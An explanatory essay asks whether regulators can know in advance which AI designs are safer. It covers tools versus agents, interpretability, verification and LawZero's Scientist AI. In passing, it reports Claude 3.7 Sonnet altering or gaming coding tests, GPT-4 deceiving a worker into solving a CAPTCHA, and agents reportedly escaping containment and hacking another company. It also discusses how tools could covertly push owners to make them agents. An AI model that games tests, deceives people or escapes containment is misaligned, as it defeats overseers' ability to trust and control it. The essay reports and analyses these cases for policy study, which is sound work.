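# Could Regulators Know in Advance Which AI Designs Are Safer?

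## What a regulator would need to know

Governments use laws, standards and official guidance to try to limit the harm that artificial intelligence (AI) causes. Much of this regulation deals with how AI is used. The European Union's AI Act, for example, prohibits some applications and requires testing, documentation and human oversight for others that it classes as high-risk. Some researchers and campaigners also want governments to steer developers' choice of design, or architecture, which covers how they build and train a system and what they connect it to. They think some designs are safer than others, and that the law should favour the safer ones or forbid the rest. A regulator who did this would have to compare designs before any of them had a track record at scale, and while experts disagreed about which were safer.

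The proposals amount to three claims: AI is safer when it is non-agentic, when people can interpret it, and when someone can verify it.

An agent is an AI system that chooses and takes a series of actions towards a goal. Asked to cut a company's travel bill, it might compare fares, cancel bookings and write to the staff. A non-agentic system, which older literature calls "tool AI", answers or advises while people decide and act. The case for non-agentic systems is that a system that pursues no goal will not resist correction, hoard resources or deceive anyone to reach one.

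Interpretability is the degree to which people can understand why a system produces its outputs. The word also refers to research that tries to increase that understanding. Some researchers reverse-engineer neural networks that were trained in the usual way, working out what their internal parts compute. Others design models so that people can follow how they produce an output. Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Benchmarks*, give linear regression and decision trees as simple examples, because a reader can easily identify the features behind a prediction. If people could understand much larger systems this way, an inspector could find a dangerous tendency in a model before it did any damage.

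Formal verification, which is verification in the strict sense, means a machine-checkable mathematical proof that a system meets a written specification stating precisely what it must or must not do. The proof covers every case within the specification, including cases nobody has tried. It does not rule out dangers that the specification omits. This limit matters most for open-ended behaviour, meaning behaviour in situations and tasks that nobody listed in advance.

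In practice, a system can have one of these properties without the others. A forecasting system with no goals may be wholly opaque, and an agent may run on rules that anyone can read. An engineer may prove that a robot's arm never exceeds a certain speed and still know little about what the robot will do with the arm. A regulator would also need to specify which hazard a design is safer against. A readable lending model may help an inspector find unfair treatment of applicants, but making a chemistry model readable does not by itself stop a poisoner from using it.

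### Testing one system and ranking a class

Someone testing a finished system only needs to know whether that model, with its particular safeguards and connections, behaves acceptably in a particular use. A developer can answer with a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for a stated use. The evidence may include test scores, but the argument also has to explain why they are relevant to that use. A regulator who finds the argument weak can reject the system without having a view about other systems.

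Ranking designs demands more, because the regulator has to judge whether systems of one kind are safer than systems of another, including systems nobody has built yet. If ten readable models pass a set of tests and ten opaque models do worse, the readable ones may also be smaller, less capable and confined to narrower tasks, and any of these differences could explain the result. A fair test would compare equally useful models, since a model that does less will usually do less harm. It would also have to account for designs that change after the developer releases them. A chatbot that only answers questions is a tool by most definitions, but a customer can turn the same model into an agent by running it in a loop, letting it send emails and feeding the replies back to it.

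These two kinds of judgement support two kinds of law. An outcome rule requires developers to show a result, such as keeping risk below a limit, but lets them choose the design. A design rule favours, requires or forbids a kind of design. Regulators need a way to measure danger for both, but only a design rule also requires them to rank designs by safety. They must often do this before the evidence that would justify the ranking exists, a difficulty called the regulatory knowledge problem.

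### From tests to unseen cases

Regulators of cars and medicines also judge products on a limited number of tests, with considerable success. Stanovsky and colleagues attribute this success to causal theory. With such a theory, a regulator can work out which cases to test and how widely each result applies. American crash rules, for example, mostly call for tests at 35 miles (56 km) an hour. Newton's second law, force equals mass times acceleration, lets the regulator draw conclusions about untested collisions. A crash at a lower speed means a gentler deceleration and so less force on the car, so a car that withstands the faster crash should withstand the slower one. Drug trials work similarly. If pharmacology explains why a dose depends on body weight, results from patients of a given weight apply to later patients of about that weight.

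In their account, deep learning, the method behind today's chatbots, has no such theory. Training adjusts billions of numerical weights until the network's outputs fit the patterns in a very large body of data. The network computes an output by multiplying the input by these weights in layer after layer, with a simple function between layers that sets how strongly each unit fires. Nothing in the calculation corresponds to a quantity, such as mass or body weight, that an engineer chose and can name. The network may rely on any correlation that improved its fit during training, including accidental ones.

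The paper's worked example is a talking toy for children. A careful regulator writes a short list of requests, some dangerous and some innocent, and checks that the toy refuses only the dangerous ones. By accident, every dangerous request on the list contains the word "help" and no innocent one does. A model that had learned only to refuse sentences containing "help" would score perfectly, but would then answer a child who typed "provide instructions for building a bomb". In a real case of this kind, some earlier models that answered questions about pictures tended to say "yes" whenever the question contained "Do you see a", whatever the picture showed. Newer models make fewer mistakes this crude, but the regulator still has to know why a model passed, and a higher score doesn't show that.

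Ordinary statistics can support some predictions about how a deep learning model will behave, without any theory of the mechanism. If an inspector draws 3,000 requests at random from those that real users send, and the model handles every one properly, the inspector can be about 95% confident that it fails on fewer than one such request in a thousand, because a model that failed at exactly that rate would handle all 3,000 properly only about 5% of the time. Drug regulators rely on the same logic whenever they approve a medicine that works for reasons nobody fully understands. Stanovsky and colleagues therefore go too far when they conclude that no benchmark, whatever its size, can currently show how a model will behave in future. They themselves grant that regulation does not need a fully accurate causal model.

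The statistical route has strict conditions, however. Later requests must resemble the sampled ones, and they will not when people find new uses for a model or an attacker searches for the one input that defeats it. The developer must also not have repeatedly adjusted the model until it passed, because a model tuned in that way fits the quirks of the test. The paper makes this point in reply to those who trust the popular benchmarks. Rare disasters are also hard to rule out, because showing by the same method that a failure rate is below one in a billion would take about three billion trials without a failure. Tests without a theory can therefore support claims about how a model handles requests like those sampled, but they provide very little support for claims about open-ended behaviour or catastrophes that would happen once.

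A regulator who ranks designs has to extrapolate twice, from the tested cases to all cases of one system and from the tested systems to the whole class. The three safety claims are attractive partly because each offers a way to support or avoid that extrapolation. Advocates of non-agentic AI attribute the worst behaviour to the pursuit of goals, which they would remove. An interpretable model would let the inspector examine the mechanism directly, and a proof would make extrapolation unnecessary within the limits of the specification. A regulator would need to know whether any of these approaches works on the systems that matter. Stanovsky and colleagues doubt that interpretability or proof does yet. They regard full verification of large models as mathematically intractable, and they find that even the smaller models researchers distil from large ones remain too complex to interpret.

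The paper advises regulators to regulate by use and to ignore a model's internals, beyond the fact that it came from deep learning. Where a malfunction would be grave, as in medical devices or border control, a human operator would have to oversee the system actively and answer for the result. In such uses, this requirement resembles a rule in favour of tool AI, but it doesn't require regulators to rank neural networks. They would still struggle to predict safety in advance, because it would now depend partly on the operator. The paper warns that operators may become a "rubber stamp", and regulators have no equivalent of Newton's law for predicting how often a tired official will catch a machine's mistake.

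### Hayek, Collingridge and David

Critics of design rules draw on a line of argument, much older than AI, about what a government can know about a technology. It starts with the economist Friedrich Hayek. *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (Hayek, 1945) argues that a central planner cannot simply collect the facts about an economy and calculate the best use of its resources, because those facts never exist in one place. A shipper knows which steamers are about to sail half-empty, and an estate agent knows of an opportunity that will be gone next week. Official statistics lose this knowledge of particular times and places, because statisticians have to lump together things whose differences may be important to a decision. Prices get round the problem. When tin becomes scarce, its price rises, and thousands of users economise on it without learning why.

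Hayek's argument is much stronger against some AI rules than others. How the nurses on a particular ward use a diagnostic model is local knowledge, and an official who prescribed the details from a capital city would get many of them wrong. Whether agents are in general more dangerous than tools is closer to a scientific question. Hayek conceded that a body of well-chosen experts may be in the best position to command scientific knowledge, though he added that this only moves the difficulty to choosing the experts. People who borrow his argument tend to leave out this concession. His argument also assumes that other people have the knowledge the planner lacks, but perhaps nobody knows which designs are safe at scale. If so, leaving the decision to developers does not give it to better-informed people, though it may produce more experiments. Prices don't supply the missing information either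 if the harm falls on people who neither buy nor sell the system.

While Hayek wrote about where knowledge lies, David Collingridge, a British scholar of science and technology, wrote about when it arrives. His 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology* described what later writers call the dilemma of control. A government can still change a technology's course early on, but too little is known about the harm at that stage to justify doing so, and "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, 2018). *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an essay in the UCLA Law Review, explains that this happens because young technologies are still changing shape, and their effects show only once people have deployed them widely and built other things around them. The essay says that the conditions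 for knowledge and for control are "often" in tension, which leaves room for exceptions.

A design rule for AI faces both halves of the dilemma at once because some of the designs being compared are newer than others. Large neural networks are widely used, so regulators have evidence about them but would find them hard to displace. Systems with proofs of their general behaviour would be easy to redirect, but little is known about them yet. Regulators would have to weigh the known dangers of neural networks against the uncertain benefits of these newer systems.

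Collingridge proposed ways for governments to act despite his dilemma rather than wait. Genus and Stirling complain that scholars cite the dilemma far more often than they engage with these remedies. He wanted governments to keep several technical options open, prefer technologies that perform tolerably even when a forecast turns out wrong, manage entrenchment, and make experts less dogmatic. He also thought that knowledge of similar decisions could help a government avoid big mistakes before anyone had experience operating the technology. For AI, his advice would favour designs that are easy to withdraw or replace, which a regulator can sometimes identify early. It would not establish that a non-agentic or readable system is safer.

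Paul David, an American economic historian, explained how an early choice can become hard to reverse. His best-known case was the QWERTY keyboard. *Paul Allen David* (Guinnane and Wright, 2023) recounts that the layout began as a chance solution to the jamming of keys on early typewriters and became the standard once leading schools taught touch-typing on it. It then remained the standard for three reasons: machines and typists had to match, the whole system grew cheaper as more people joined it, and people could not easily recover the effort they had put into learning one layout. In 1987 David turned to standards in information technology and compared governments to "blind giants". A public agency has the most influence over such a technology in the short period before the market settles on a standard, which is also when it knows least about which standard deserves support. He thought governments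 should keep the choice open for longer than impatient firms would like and pay for better information in the meantime, rather than pick winners.

Critics replied that the losses from such accidents cannot be large, because people who stand to gain from a better arrangement will find a way to reach it. How far this applies to AI depends on how firmly developers and their customers are tied to one design. A business that uses a model through plain text can often switch to another in an afternoon, but chips, software and engineers' training make switching harder. The early motor industry is perhaps a closer parallel than the typewriter. Guinnane and Wright, drawing on the economist Brian Arthur, note that steam, petrol and electric cars competed in 1890, each with its own engineers and enthusiasts. An official who had to name the safest that year would have known little about what roads full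 of any of them would be like. David's argument shows why a mistaken choice at such a moment could last, whether a ministry or a firm with great market power made it, but it doesn't provide a way to tell which choice would be the mistake.

### What experts disagree about

Hayek's remark about choosing the experts becomes pressing when the experts disagree, and in AI they disagree about several kinds of things. Some disputes are about words. One researcher calls a chatbot with a search engine an agent, while another reserves the term for systems that pursue a goal for days, though the two may agree on all the facts. "Interpretable" is at least as ambiguous, since it can describe a decision tree that fits on one page or a huge network of which researchers have explained a few parts. A legislature can settle these disputes by defining the terms in law, but developers may learn to design around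 the definitions.

Other disputes concern present facts, such as whether anyone today can explain why a particular frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose models of its date) refused one request and granted another, or whether a given readable model performs as well as an opaque one on the same task. Experiments and audits can answer such questions, at least for the systems examined. Disputes about forecasts are harder to settle because a regulator has to decide before any audit could test them. People who agree about what researchers can do now may still disagree about whether, over the next five years, researchers' ability to explain models will catch up with the models' growth or fall further behind, and whether tools will stay competitive or customers will insist on agents.

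Surveys of AI researchers help a regulator only to the extent that they separate definitions, hazards and time periods. The question "Are interpretable models safer?" would combine answers about decision trees with answers about reverse-engineered networks, and opinions about today with hopes for 2030. A more useful survey would define the type of model, specify the hazard, have separate questions about the present and the future, and let respondents answer with probabilities. It would also report how many respondents work on the method they are rating, since people tend to work on methods they expect to succeed.

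### How much knowledge is enough

Some critics think no amount of such work could justify a design rule. *Artificial Intelligence, Natural Ignorance*, the International Center for Law & Economics' 2026 response to President Donald Trump's executive order on advanced AI, dismisses the American debate over whether Washington or the states should regulate. It argues that neither has "the knowledge necessary to determine what AI should become" and that government cannot regulate AI effectively at all. The think tank, which draws on the Austrian and Virginia schools of political economy, also argues that political incentives would turn limited oversight into expansive control even if regulators were well informed.

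The argument about incentives may be right, and better evidence on AI designs would not answer it. The argument from knowledge, however, overstates what a regulator needs to know. Determining what AI should become is a planner's task, and hardly any regulator attempts it. An agency that licenses medicines, for example, does not decide what medicine should become. A regulator comparing two designs on a single hazard needs only enough confidence to act, and how much is enough depends on the stakes. Stanovsky and colleagues, who are highly sceptical of present tests, likewise ask only for the best causal theory available at the time.

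An illustration with invented numbers makes the point exact. Suppose that a rule requiring a favoured design costs society 10, in whatever unit one likes. If the design really is safer, the rule averts harm of 100. If it is not, the rule adds harm of 50, perhaps because developers abandon something that was working. Write p for the probability that the design is safer. The expected value of the rule is then

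100p − 50(1 − p) − 10 = 150p − 60,

which is above zero whenever p exceeds 40%. A regulator could be more likely wrong than right and still do good on average. If a wrong choice adds no harm and merely wastes the 10, the threshold falls to 10%. If a wrong choice adds harm of 200, it rises to 70%. The size of the damage from a mistake therefore matters as much as the odds of making one, and regulators may find it easier to estimate, since it depends heavily on whether they can reverse the rule.

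Even when the probability passes the threshold, the regulator may do better to wait. At p = 50% the rule is worth 15 today. If a decisive test is on the way, the regulator could wait and impose the rule only if the design proved safer. That gives an even chance of gaining 90 and otherwise nothing, which is worth 45 minus the loss from delay. Waiting is therefore better as long as that loss is less than 30.

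The advantage of waiting shrinks quickly when the test is imperfect, so the doubts about inference from tests matter here. If the test is right 80% of the time, whichever answer is correct, waiting is worth 30 before subtracting any loss from delay. At 60%, waiting is worth 15, the same as acting immediately, so any loss from delay would make it the worse choice.

People may be harmed while a regulator waits. Stanovsky and colleagues cite thalidomide, which manufacturers sold for morning sickness and which caused severe birth defects in thousands of infants before regulators tightened the rules for new drugs. Entrenchment also raises the cost of imposing a rule later, as Collingridge described. In the illustration, if that cost rose from 10 to 70 while the regulator waited for the decisive test, the value of waiting would drop from 45 to 15, erasing the whole advantage of knowing the answer.

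## The proposal to build tools instead of agents

The debate over non-agentic AI has gone on long enough that later events can test each side's predictions. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012), Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, made an early and influential case for building non-agentic AI. He was assessing a small research group that studied how to give a very powerful AI safe goals, and he objected that its staff simply assumed such an AI would be an agent. He thought developers could instead build something closer to a mapping program.

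### A program that shows its plan

Google Maps compares possible routes, scores each on such things as distance and likely traffic, and displays the best. A driver who dislikes the result can change a setting and look again. In the part of the post that a reader copied out as *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*, Karnofsky split this kind of work into two steps. The program begins by finding the action that scores highest on some measure. If A is the set of possible actions, D the data and P the measure, it looks for

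a* = the action a in A for which P(a, D) is largest.

A tool then displays a*, along with its likely effects and the main alternatives, while an agent carries it out. If programmers can separate choosing an action from carrying it out, they can leave out the second step. Karnofsky believed that almost all existing software allowed this separation. He also suspected, without high confidence, that intelligence did, since a system presumably has to score its options before it takes one. The tool is not instructed to maximise a quantity in the world, so he saw no reason for it to deceive its user.

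He had already heard several objections. Some people expected AI to improve itself and become an agent on the way. He replied that programmers could put a tool through a fixed number of rounds of improvement and end up with a better tool. Others feared that a tool would seize data to score its options, but in his design the tool worked with the data it was given and could only recommend collecting more. A third group told him that somebody would build an agent anyway, to gain power before rival teams did. He answered that even if that were true, the remedy was security measures to stop people from launching unsafe agents. That answer matters to a regulator because he conceded that people might not use a safer design even if one existed.

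Eliezer Yudkowsky, the institute's best-known researcher, replied later that year that the hard part was displaying the results. A planner powerful enough to be worth consulting searches through far more possibilities than anyone could read. Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat the world champion in 1997, could recommend a pawn move, but its full reason for the move was a search through an enormous number of positions. The program therefore has to pick a short explanation, and its designers have to define what makes an explanation good. If they score explanations by how accurate the user's expectations turn out to be, a gloomy forecast that makes the user give up, and so comes true, would score well. If they score explanations by how good the outcome is, a useful falsehood may score higher than the truth. Yudkowsky thought that defining a safe measure for a tool took much the same expertise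 as defining safe goals for an agent, though he did not say that any particular failure was certain.

He also denied that software normally consults people before acting. Computers reallocate memory and cars change their fuel mix without their owners' approval, and trading programs place orders within microseconds. Users notice the programs that prompt them and overlook the rest.

Yudkowsky's worry applies to some tools much more than others. The danger he described begins when developers train a system on how people respond to its answers, because its answers then work as actions, chosen for their effect on people. Chatbot developers now routinely do this by training models on human ratings. Google Maps, by contrast, does not choose its words for their effect on the driver. A regulator could ask a developer whether it trains a system on people's responses without deciding whether tools as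 a class are safe.

By 2016 Karnofsky partly agreed with his critics. He announced the change in *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (2016) and gave his reasons in the longer *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*. Deep learning made it very hard to see how a program reached its result, which weakened the case for relying on a tool's display. Reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions and training strengthens those that earn a reward, looked like a quicker route to a working agent than to a working tool. He still saw some potential in tools.

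Karnofsky had also been wrong about the experts. Because few AI researchers endorsed the institute's worries in 2012, he had assumed that they knew a strong counterargument, probably the distinction between tools and agents. After the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* drew researchers into the debate, Karnofsky saw none of them make that argument. He concluded that no established field had the relevant expertise. An official who polled AI researchers in 2012 would mostly have been asking people who had not considered the question.

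### Why tools might not stay tools

Even if tools are safer, people may turn them into agents. The pseudonymous essayist Gwern Branwen gave two reasons to expect this in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, first published in 2016 and revised since.

His economic argument uses Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering about processes with several steps. If a person accounts for a fraction f of the total time, and the machine's part becomes s times faster, the whole process speeds up by a factor of

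1 / (f + (1 − f)/s).

If a human takes up a fraction f of the time a task needs, speeding up the machine alone can never make the task more than 1/f times as fast. A trading program whose human supervisor takes up half the time can therefore never run more than twice as fast as it does now. The pressure to remove the person also grows as machines improve. If a job takes a machine nine hours and its reviewer one, dropping the review saves a tenth of the time. Once the machine is ten times faster, its part takes only 54 minutes, and dropping the review cuts the total time by more than half.

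Gwern adds that people usually want a result, such as reaching a destination, and accept advice, such as directions, as a substitute. The person acting on a tool's advice may also stop contributing much. In "advanced chess", where people play with a computer's help, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later they picked from the program's suggestions, and from about 2007 human errors, including mouse slips, increasingly decided games.

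This argument is strongest where speed matters most or labour is the main cost. It is weaker where a mistake would be very damaging or the law requires a person to sign off. Gwern is predicting what happens in an open market, and he grants that regulation and fear of rare disasters may slow or stop the spread of agents. A rule in favour of tools could still work, but firms would have a lasting reason to evade it, which would grow stronger as the technology improved. The chess example also weakens the safety case for tools, because a human reviewer who adds more errors than he removes does not make the system safer.

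The technical argument is that freedom to act makes a system more intelligent as well as more useful. A learner that picks its own examples can need far fewer of them. Suppose a program has to find a cut-off between 0 and 1, where every case below it is a "no" and every case above it is a "yes". It needs on the order of 1,000 random examples to place the cut-off to within a thousandth. If it can choose each example, it can halve the remaining interval every time, so ten are enough, because 2 to the power of 10 is 1,024. AlphaGo, the Go program from Google's DeepMind, first learned to predict human players' moves, and it became superhuman only after playing against itself. Gwern also gives a short proof that, with enough data, the best agent must perform at least as well as the best tool, because an agent can always choose to do nothing except communicate.

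The proof is sound but does not show how large the gap is. It also has no bearing on safety, since an agent's wider range of behaviour includes harmful behaviour. Gwern counts many choices within a computation as actions, such as which part of a picture a network focuses on, and a network can make those choices without any power over the outside world. A system that learned by acting also does not have to keep acting. A developer can let it experiment in a simulation, then stop the training and sell the result as an adviser. The technical argument therefore gives developers more reason to train systems to act than to let the finished product act.

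In *Tools want to become agents*, Stuart Armstrong, a researcher on AI risk, described how a tool's advice could lead to it becoming an agent. He imagined an owner asking a tool for the best plan to reach a goal with the resources available. Those resources include the tool itself, which may be more capable than anyone on the staff, so for many goals the best plan is to turn it into an agent with that goal. The tool need not recommend this openly. A complicated plan might have the same effect as a by-product, or might lead the owner to consult the tool constantly and always follow its advice.

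A commenter objected that a tool instructed to do something finite and then stop would not create an agent, because the agent would not stop. Armstrong answered that an instruction to suggest a plan and stop does not limit what the plan contains. His basic argument requires only that the tool count itself among the available means, not that it have desires. He also suggested that a tool might hide this part of its plan, but that would require something like a preference about the outcome, which Karnofsky's design was meant to lack. Armstrong claimed to have shown the effect only in a toy case and left open how far it applied to real systems.

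Long tasks create a different pressure. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It*, links the length of a task to the initiative it requires. The reason is that small error rates compound over many steps. A system that gets each step right 99% of the time will complete 500 steps without an error in fewer than 1% of attempts. If it catches and repairs nine errors out of ten, it will succeed in about 61%. To make those repairs, it must keep comparing its work with the aim and change course when they diverge, which people commonly call goal-directed behaviour.

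A program could persist through every setback in a job and still stop at a deadline or on command. The arithmetic therefore does not support some researchers' inference that a system skilled at getting round obstacles will treat a person who tries to switch it off as another obstacle. But developers would have to train the system to distinguish setbacks from reasons to stop, and tests on short tasks may not show whether they have succeeded.

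### Drexler's bounded services

*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) gave the fullest reply to people who thought advanced AI had to be an agent. K. Eric Drexler, an engineer then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, expected developers to reach very advanced AI by building many services, each with a bounded task such as translating a text or designing a component. Some services would develop new ones, and others would coordinate the rest. He thought that together they could do anything a single general agent could, which would leave little reason to build one. Because the services would be separate and different, developers could also have some check or attack the work of others.

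Drexler answered Yudkowsky's worry about advice by suggesting that developers score an adviser on how good the results would be if the client followed its suggestion, and not on whether the client follows it. The adviser would then gain nothing by manipulating the client. In response to the economic argument, he held that competition gave people little incentive to hand over strategic decisions. This is plausible, since a board that decides once a year where to build a factory loses little by taking a week to decide, while a trader has to act much faster.

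Drexler acknowledged that there was "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe agents. Powerful services would make general agents easier to build, and he thought people would probably build them "unless actively prevented". Linked services might also start to behave like an agent even if nobody had designed them to. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who had discussed the ideas with Drexler at length, called them important in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019) but doubted many of the conclusions.

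A narrower case for tools accepts that people will wrap them in software that acts. If the core of the system only predicts, it has no stake in the outcome, and engineers can read and restrict the ordinary code around it. LawZero, a research organisation, is developing a predictor on this principle. But people with goals wrote most of the text from which language models learn. Gwern considered this sort of worry mostly theoretical until he saw how well GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, could imitate agents after training only to predict text. If someone asks such a model what a determined negotiator would write next and sends the answer, the recipient is in effect dealing with a negotiator. A predictor at the core still has an advantage because the imitation ends when the operator stops asking for it, though that advantage shrinks if the operator has automated the requests.

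### From text predictors to personal agents

The technology developers later built fitted neither Gwern's forecast nor Drexler's very well. A language model begins as a predictor of text. It assigns a probability to each possible next fragment, and a program picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. By learning to predict text, models acquired a wide range of knowledge and skill without acting on anything, which counts against the strongest reading of Gwern's technical argument. They were also general, whereas Drexler had pictured a collection of specialised systems. He acknowledged in 2023 that they were far from anything he had anticipated.

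Turning a predictor into an agent took very little code. A wrapper program gives the model a text containing a goal and a list of available commands, such as searching the web or running a script. The model continues the text with a command. The wrapper carries out the command, adds the command and its result to the text, and passes everything back to the model. Karnofsky was right that programmers could separate planning from acting, but the instruction to act sits outside the model, where anyone with access can easily add it.

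Early wrappers often repeated steps without making progress. Developers improved on them by training models on the tasks themselves. A model attempts a job many times, and a checker scores each attempt, for example by running tests on the code the model wrote. Training then makes the successful sequences more likely. Because this changes the model itself, a customer who removes the wrapper still has a model shaped by what earned high scores, as well as by what people tend to write. The scores can also reward behavior that nobody wanted. *If Anyone Builds It* quotes Anthropic's report on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a 2025 model that sometimes passed coding tests by returning the expected values directly or by altering the tests.

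Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in January 2025 that the first agents might "join the workforce" that year, and Microsoft, Google and xAI all promoted agents in the following months. The organisation METR found that the length of tasks AI can complete was growing exponentially.

In September 2026 two companies released personal agents to the public. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026), published on 8 September, advertised an agent that "proactively helps people meet their goals". Three weeks later OpenAI launched a rival called Dots at its annual developer event (Forlini, *OpenAI unveils 'dots' to rival to Meta's Muse*, 2026). OpenAI's *Introducing dots* (2026) describes an agent that is always running, has its own computer in the cloud and can connect to more than 4,000 apps. CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent* lists scheduling meetings, arranging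 travel and debugging computer systems among Dots' uses.

People took up Muse quickly. Within weeks of the launch, more than 3 million were giving it at least one instruction a week, according to internal data cited in The Information's *Meta's Muse Tops 3 Million Weekly Users*. By 21 October, more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts, according to CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026). *AI Muse Already Has Over 10 Million Users* (Syzov, 2026), a Ukrainian news report, reports that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told investors that about a quarter of those who had created a Muse used it daily, which implies about 2.5 million daily users. It adds that Meta is building capacity for more than a billion people.

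Meta's business plan for Muse also follows Gwern's logic. Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse* that Meta intends to charge businesses a fee when Muse helps them complete a sale. Zuckerberg expects Muse to bring in more revenue per user than Meta's apps do, Bell (2026) reports in *Mark Zuckerberg says Meta is 'entering a new phase' with Muse*. These are Meta's hopes for its own product, and it expects a profit only once Muse has grown. Far more people still use chatbots, but the early demand for Muse supports the claim that many users want results as well as advice. It also suggests that Armstrong's route was unnecessary, because people connected agents to their email, calendars and bank accounts without waiting for a tool to recommend it.

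### What a regulator could have known

In 2012 a regulator would have had plausible arguments on both sides and no general AI to examine. Officials could see that route planners left the decision to a driver, while trading programs acted without human approval. A rule in favour of displaying plans would have applied to trading software, autopilots and engine controllers. Whether people could react fast enough was a real question for each of those, but regulators would have learned little about a future general system by answering it.

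The case for tools would have looked stronger in 2020. GPT-3, the most general system of its day, only produced text, while the most impressive systems that acted were confined to games. An official who applied Karnofsky's definition would have classed GPT-3 as a tool and encouraged developers to build more like it. Gwern and Drexler had already published their opposing forecasts, and Karnofsky had expressed his doubts four years earlier. GPT-3's ability to imitate agents was a warning, but it took some imagination to foresee a product that books flights. A rule favouring tools would have promoted the kind of model that companies later used to build agents.

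By 2023 regulators could watch developers turn tools into agents. In March OpenAI announced plugins that let ChatGPT use other companies' services, and a developer released Auto-GPT, which ran OpenAI's GPT-4 model in a loop. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 described a test in which the model told a worker that it had a vision impairment, so that he would solve a puzzle designed to keep machines out. The model needed only text to get the worker to act, so restricting a model to text output gives little protection when the person reading the text doesn't know he is helping an AI.

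Officials in 2023 therefore had good evidence that people would turn tools into agents. The early loops failed so often that officials could not tell how reliable agents would become, and they did not know how much harm agents would do. Collingridge's dilemma was milder than usual here, because officials understood one part of the problem while control was still easy, since few businesses depended on agents yet. A limited rule about connecting models to other software would have required understanding only that part.

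### Which systems a rule would cover

Any legal definition of "passive" AI has to specify what it classifies. For a rule favouring tools, that choice determines whether the rule covers a model that a customer later connects to other software. If the rule classifies the model at release, a text predictor counts as a tool and the rule doesn't cover the later connection. Classifying the whole system in use would cover the connection, but it would make the customer responsible, and a regulator cannot inspect every small firm that writes a wrapper. Lawmakers could instead restrict any model that someone could easily turn into an agent, but that includes almost every capable language model, so the rule would restrict language models in general and no longer favour tools.

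Regulators could reach the products of 2026 more easily than the home-made agents of 2023. OpenAI gives each Dot a computer in the cloud, so the company that trained the model also runs the loop, and a regulator could hold it responsible for both. OpenAI's announcement has sections on permissions and on how users review and approve actions. A law could require users' approval for actions such as payments or messages to strangers, which would turn the agent back into a tool at those moments. The law would not reach customers who run a freely downloadable model on their own machines, or agents that a developer uses only in-house. Approval might also become a formality, which Stanovsky and colleagues feared could happen to human oversight in general. Gwern describes similar pressure on oversight in the American drone programme, where the air force struggled to find enough pilots to oversee its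 aircraft.

How much such a rule would achieve also depends on how much safer tools are than agents, which varies with the hazard. A program that can only display text cannot spend money or enter another computer unless someone or something carries out what it wrote. Agents can do such things against their developers' wishes. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* reports that in July 2026 OpenAI agents escaped containment during a safety exercise and hacked another company. Tools therefore have a clear advantage against unauthorised action, but less of one against deliberate misuse, since a criminal can carry out a tool's advice himself. Tools can also do harm when many people follow the same advice. Gwern notes that drivers who follow the same mapping app can clog an area's roads, though the app controls none of the cars.

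The invented numbers from the previous section show why a regulator needs both answers. There, a rule cost 10, averted harm of 100 if the favoured design was safer and added harm of 50 if it was not. Let p again be the probability that tools are safer, and let q be the share of them that stay tools once people are using them. If those that become agents avert no harm, and the rule's costs stay the same, its expected value is

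100pq − 50(1 − p) − 10.

At p = 80% this comes to 80q − 20. The rule is worth 60 if every tool stays a tool and nothing if only a quarter do. If fewer than a quarter do, the rule does more harm than good, even though the regulator is probably right that tools are safer.

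## Scientist AI, a predictor designed to have no goals

A language model that only writes text may still behave like an agent, because it learned from people with goals and developers then rewarded it for answers people liked. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, wants to remove both influences from training. He founded LawZero, a nonprofit in Montreal, in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropic backers, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*. LawZero's design, Scientist AI, centres on a model that should be able to predict what agents do without becoming an agent itself.

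LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) uses the term "implicit agency" for goal-seeking that nobody asked for and that may not show in a system's answers. Flattery is a mild form, and resistance to being shut down is a serious one. In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026) treat agency as a matter of degree that depends on what a system can do, how strongly it favours some outcomes over others, and how intelligent it is. They want a highly intelligent system that can do little and has weak preferences about outcomes. Karnofsky's tool mainly limited what a program could do, whereas Scientist AI is also meant to limit preferences inside the model.

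### From records to probabilities

The system's core, the Predictor, takes a statement and some context and returns the probability that the statement is true. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example of the statement that it will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030, which the Predictor might give a probability of 0.05. A language model, by contrast, assigns probabilities only to the next words of a text.

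The Predictor's target is a Bayesian posterior, meaning the probabilities that a reasoner would hold after starting from a stated prior and updating on the evidence by the rules of probability. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, write it as

Pₙ(y | x) = P₀(y | x, Dₙ),

where y is the statement, x the context, P₀ the prior and Dₙ a fixed set of n records. The prior ranges over causal models of the world and favours those with short descriptions. A model gains weight when it explains the records well. Suppose that, after updating, one theory of a disease has a weight of 70% and its rival 30%, and that a drug has a 90% chance of working under the first theory and 20% under the rival. The posterior probability that the drug works is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2, or 69%.

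Nobody can compute this sum over all possible theories, so a neural network, Q, learns to approximate the result. Another network, the Explainer, proposes a few hypotheses that might be relevant to the question, and Q estimates how probable they are and averages over them. The design can tolerate misleading arguments from the Explainer because Q evaluates them. People can also read the Explainer's proposals.

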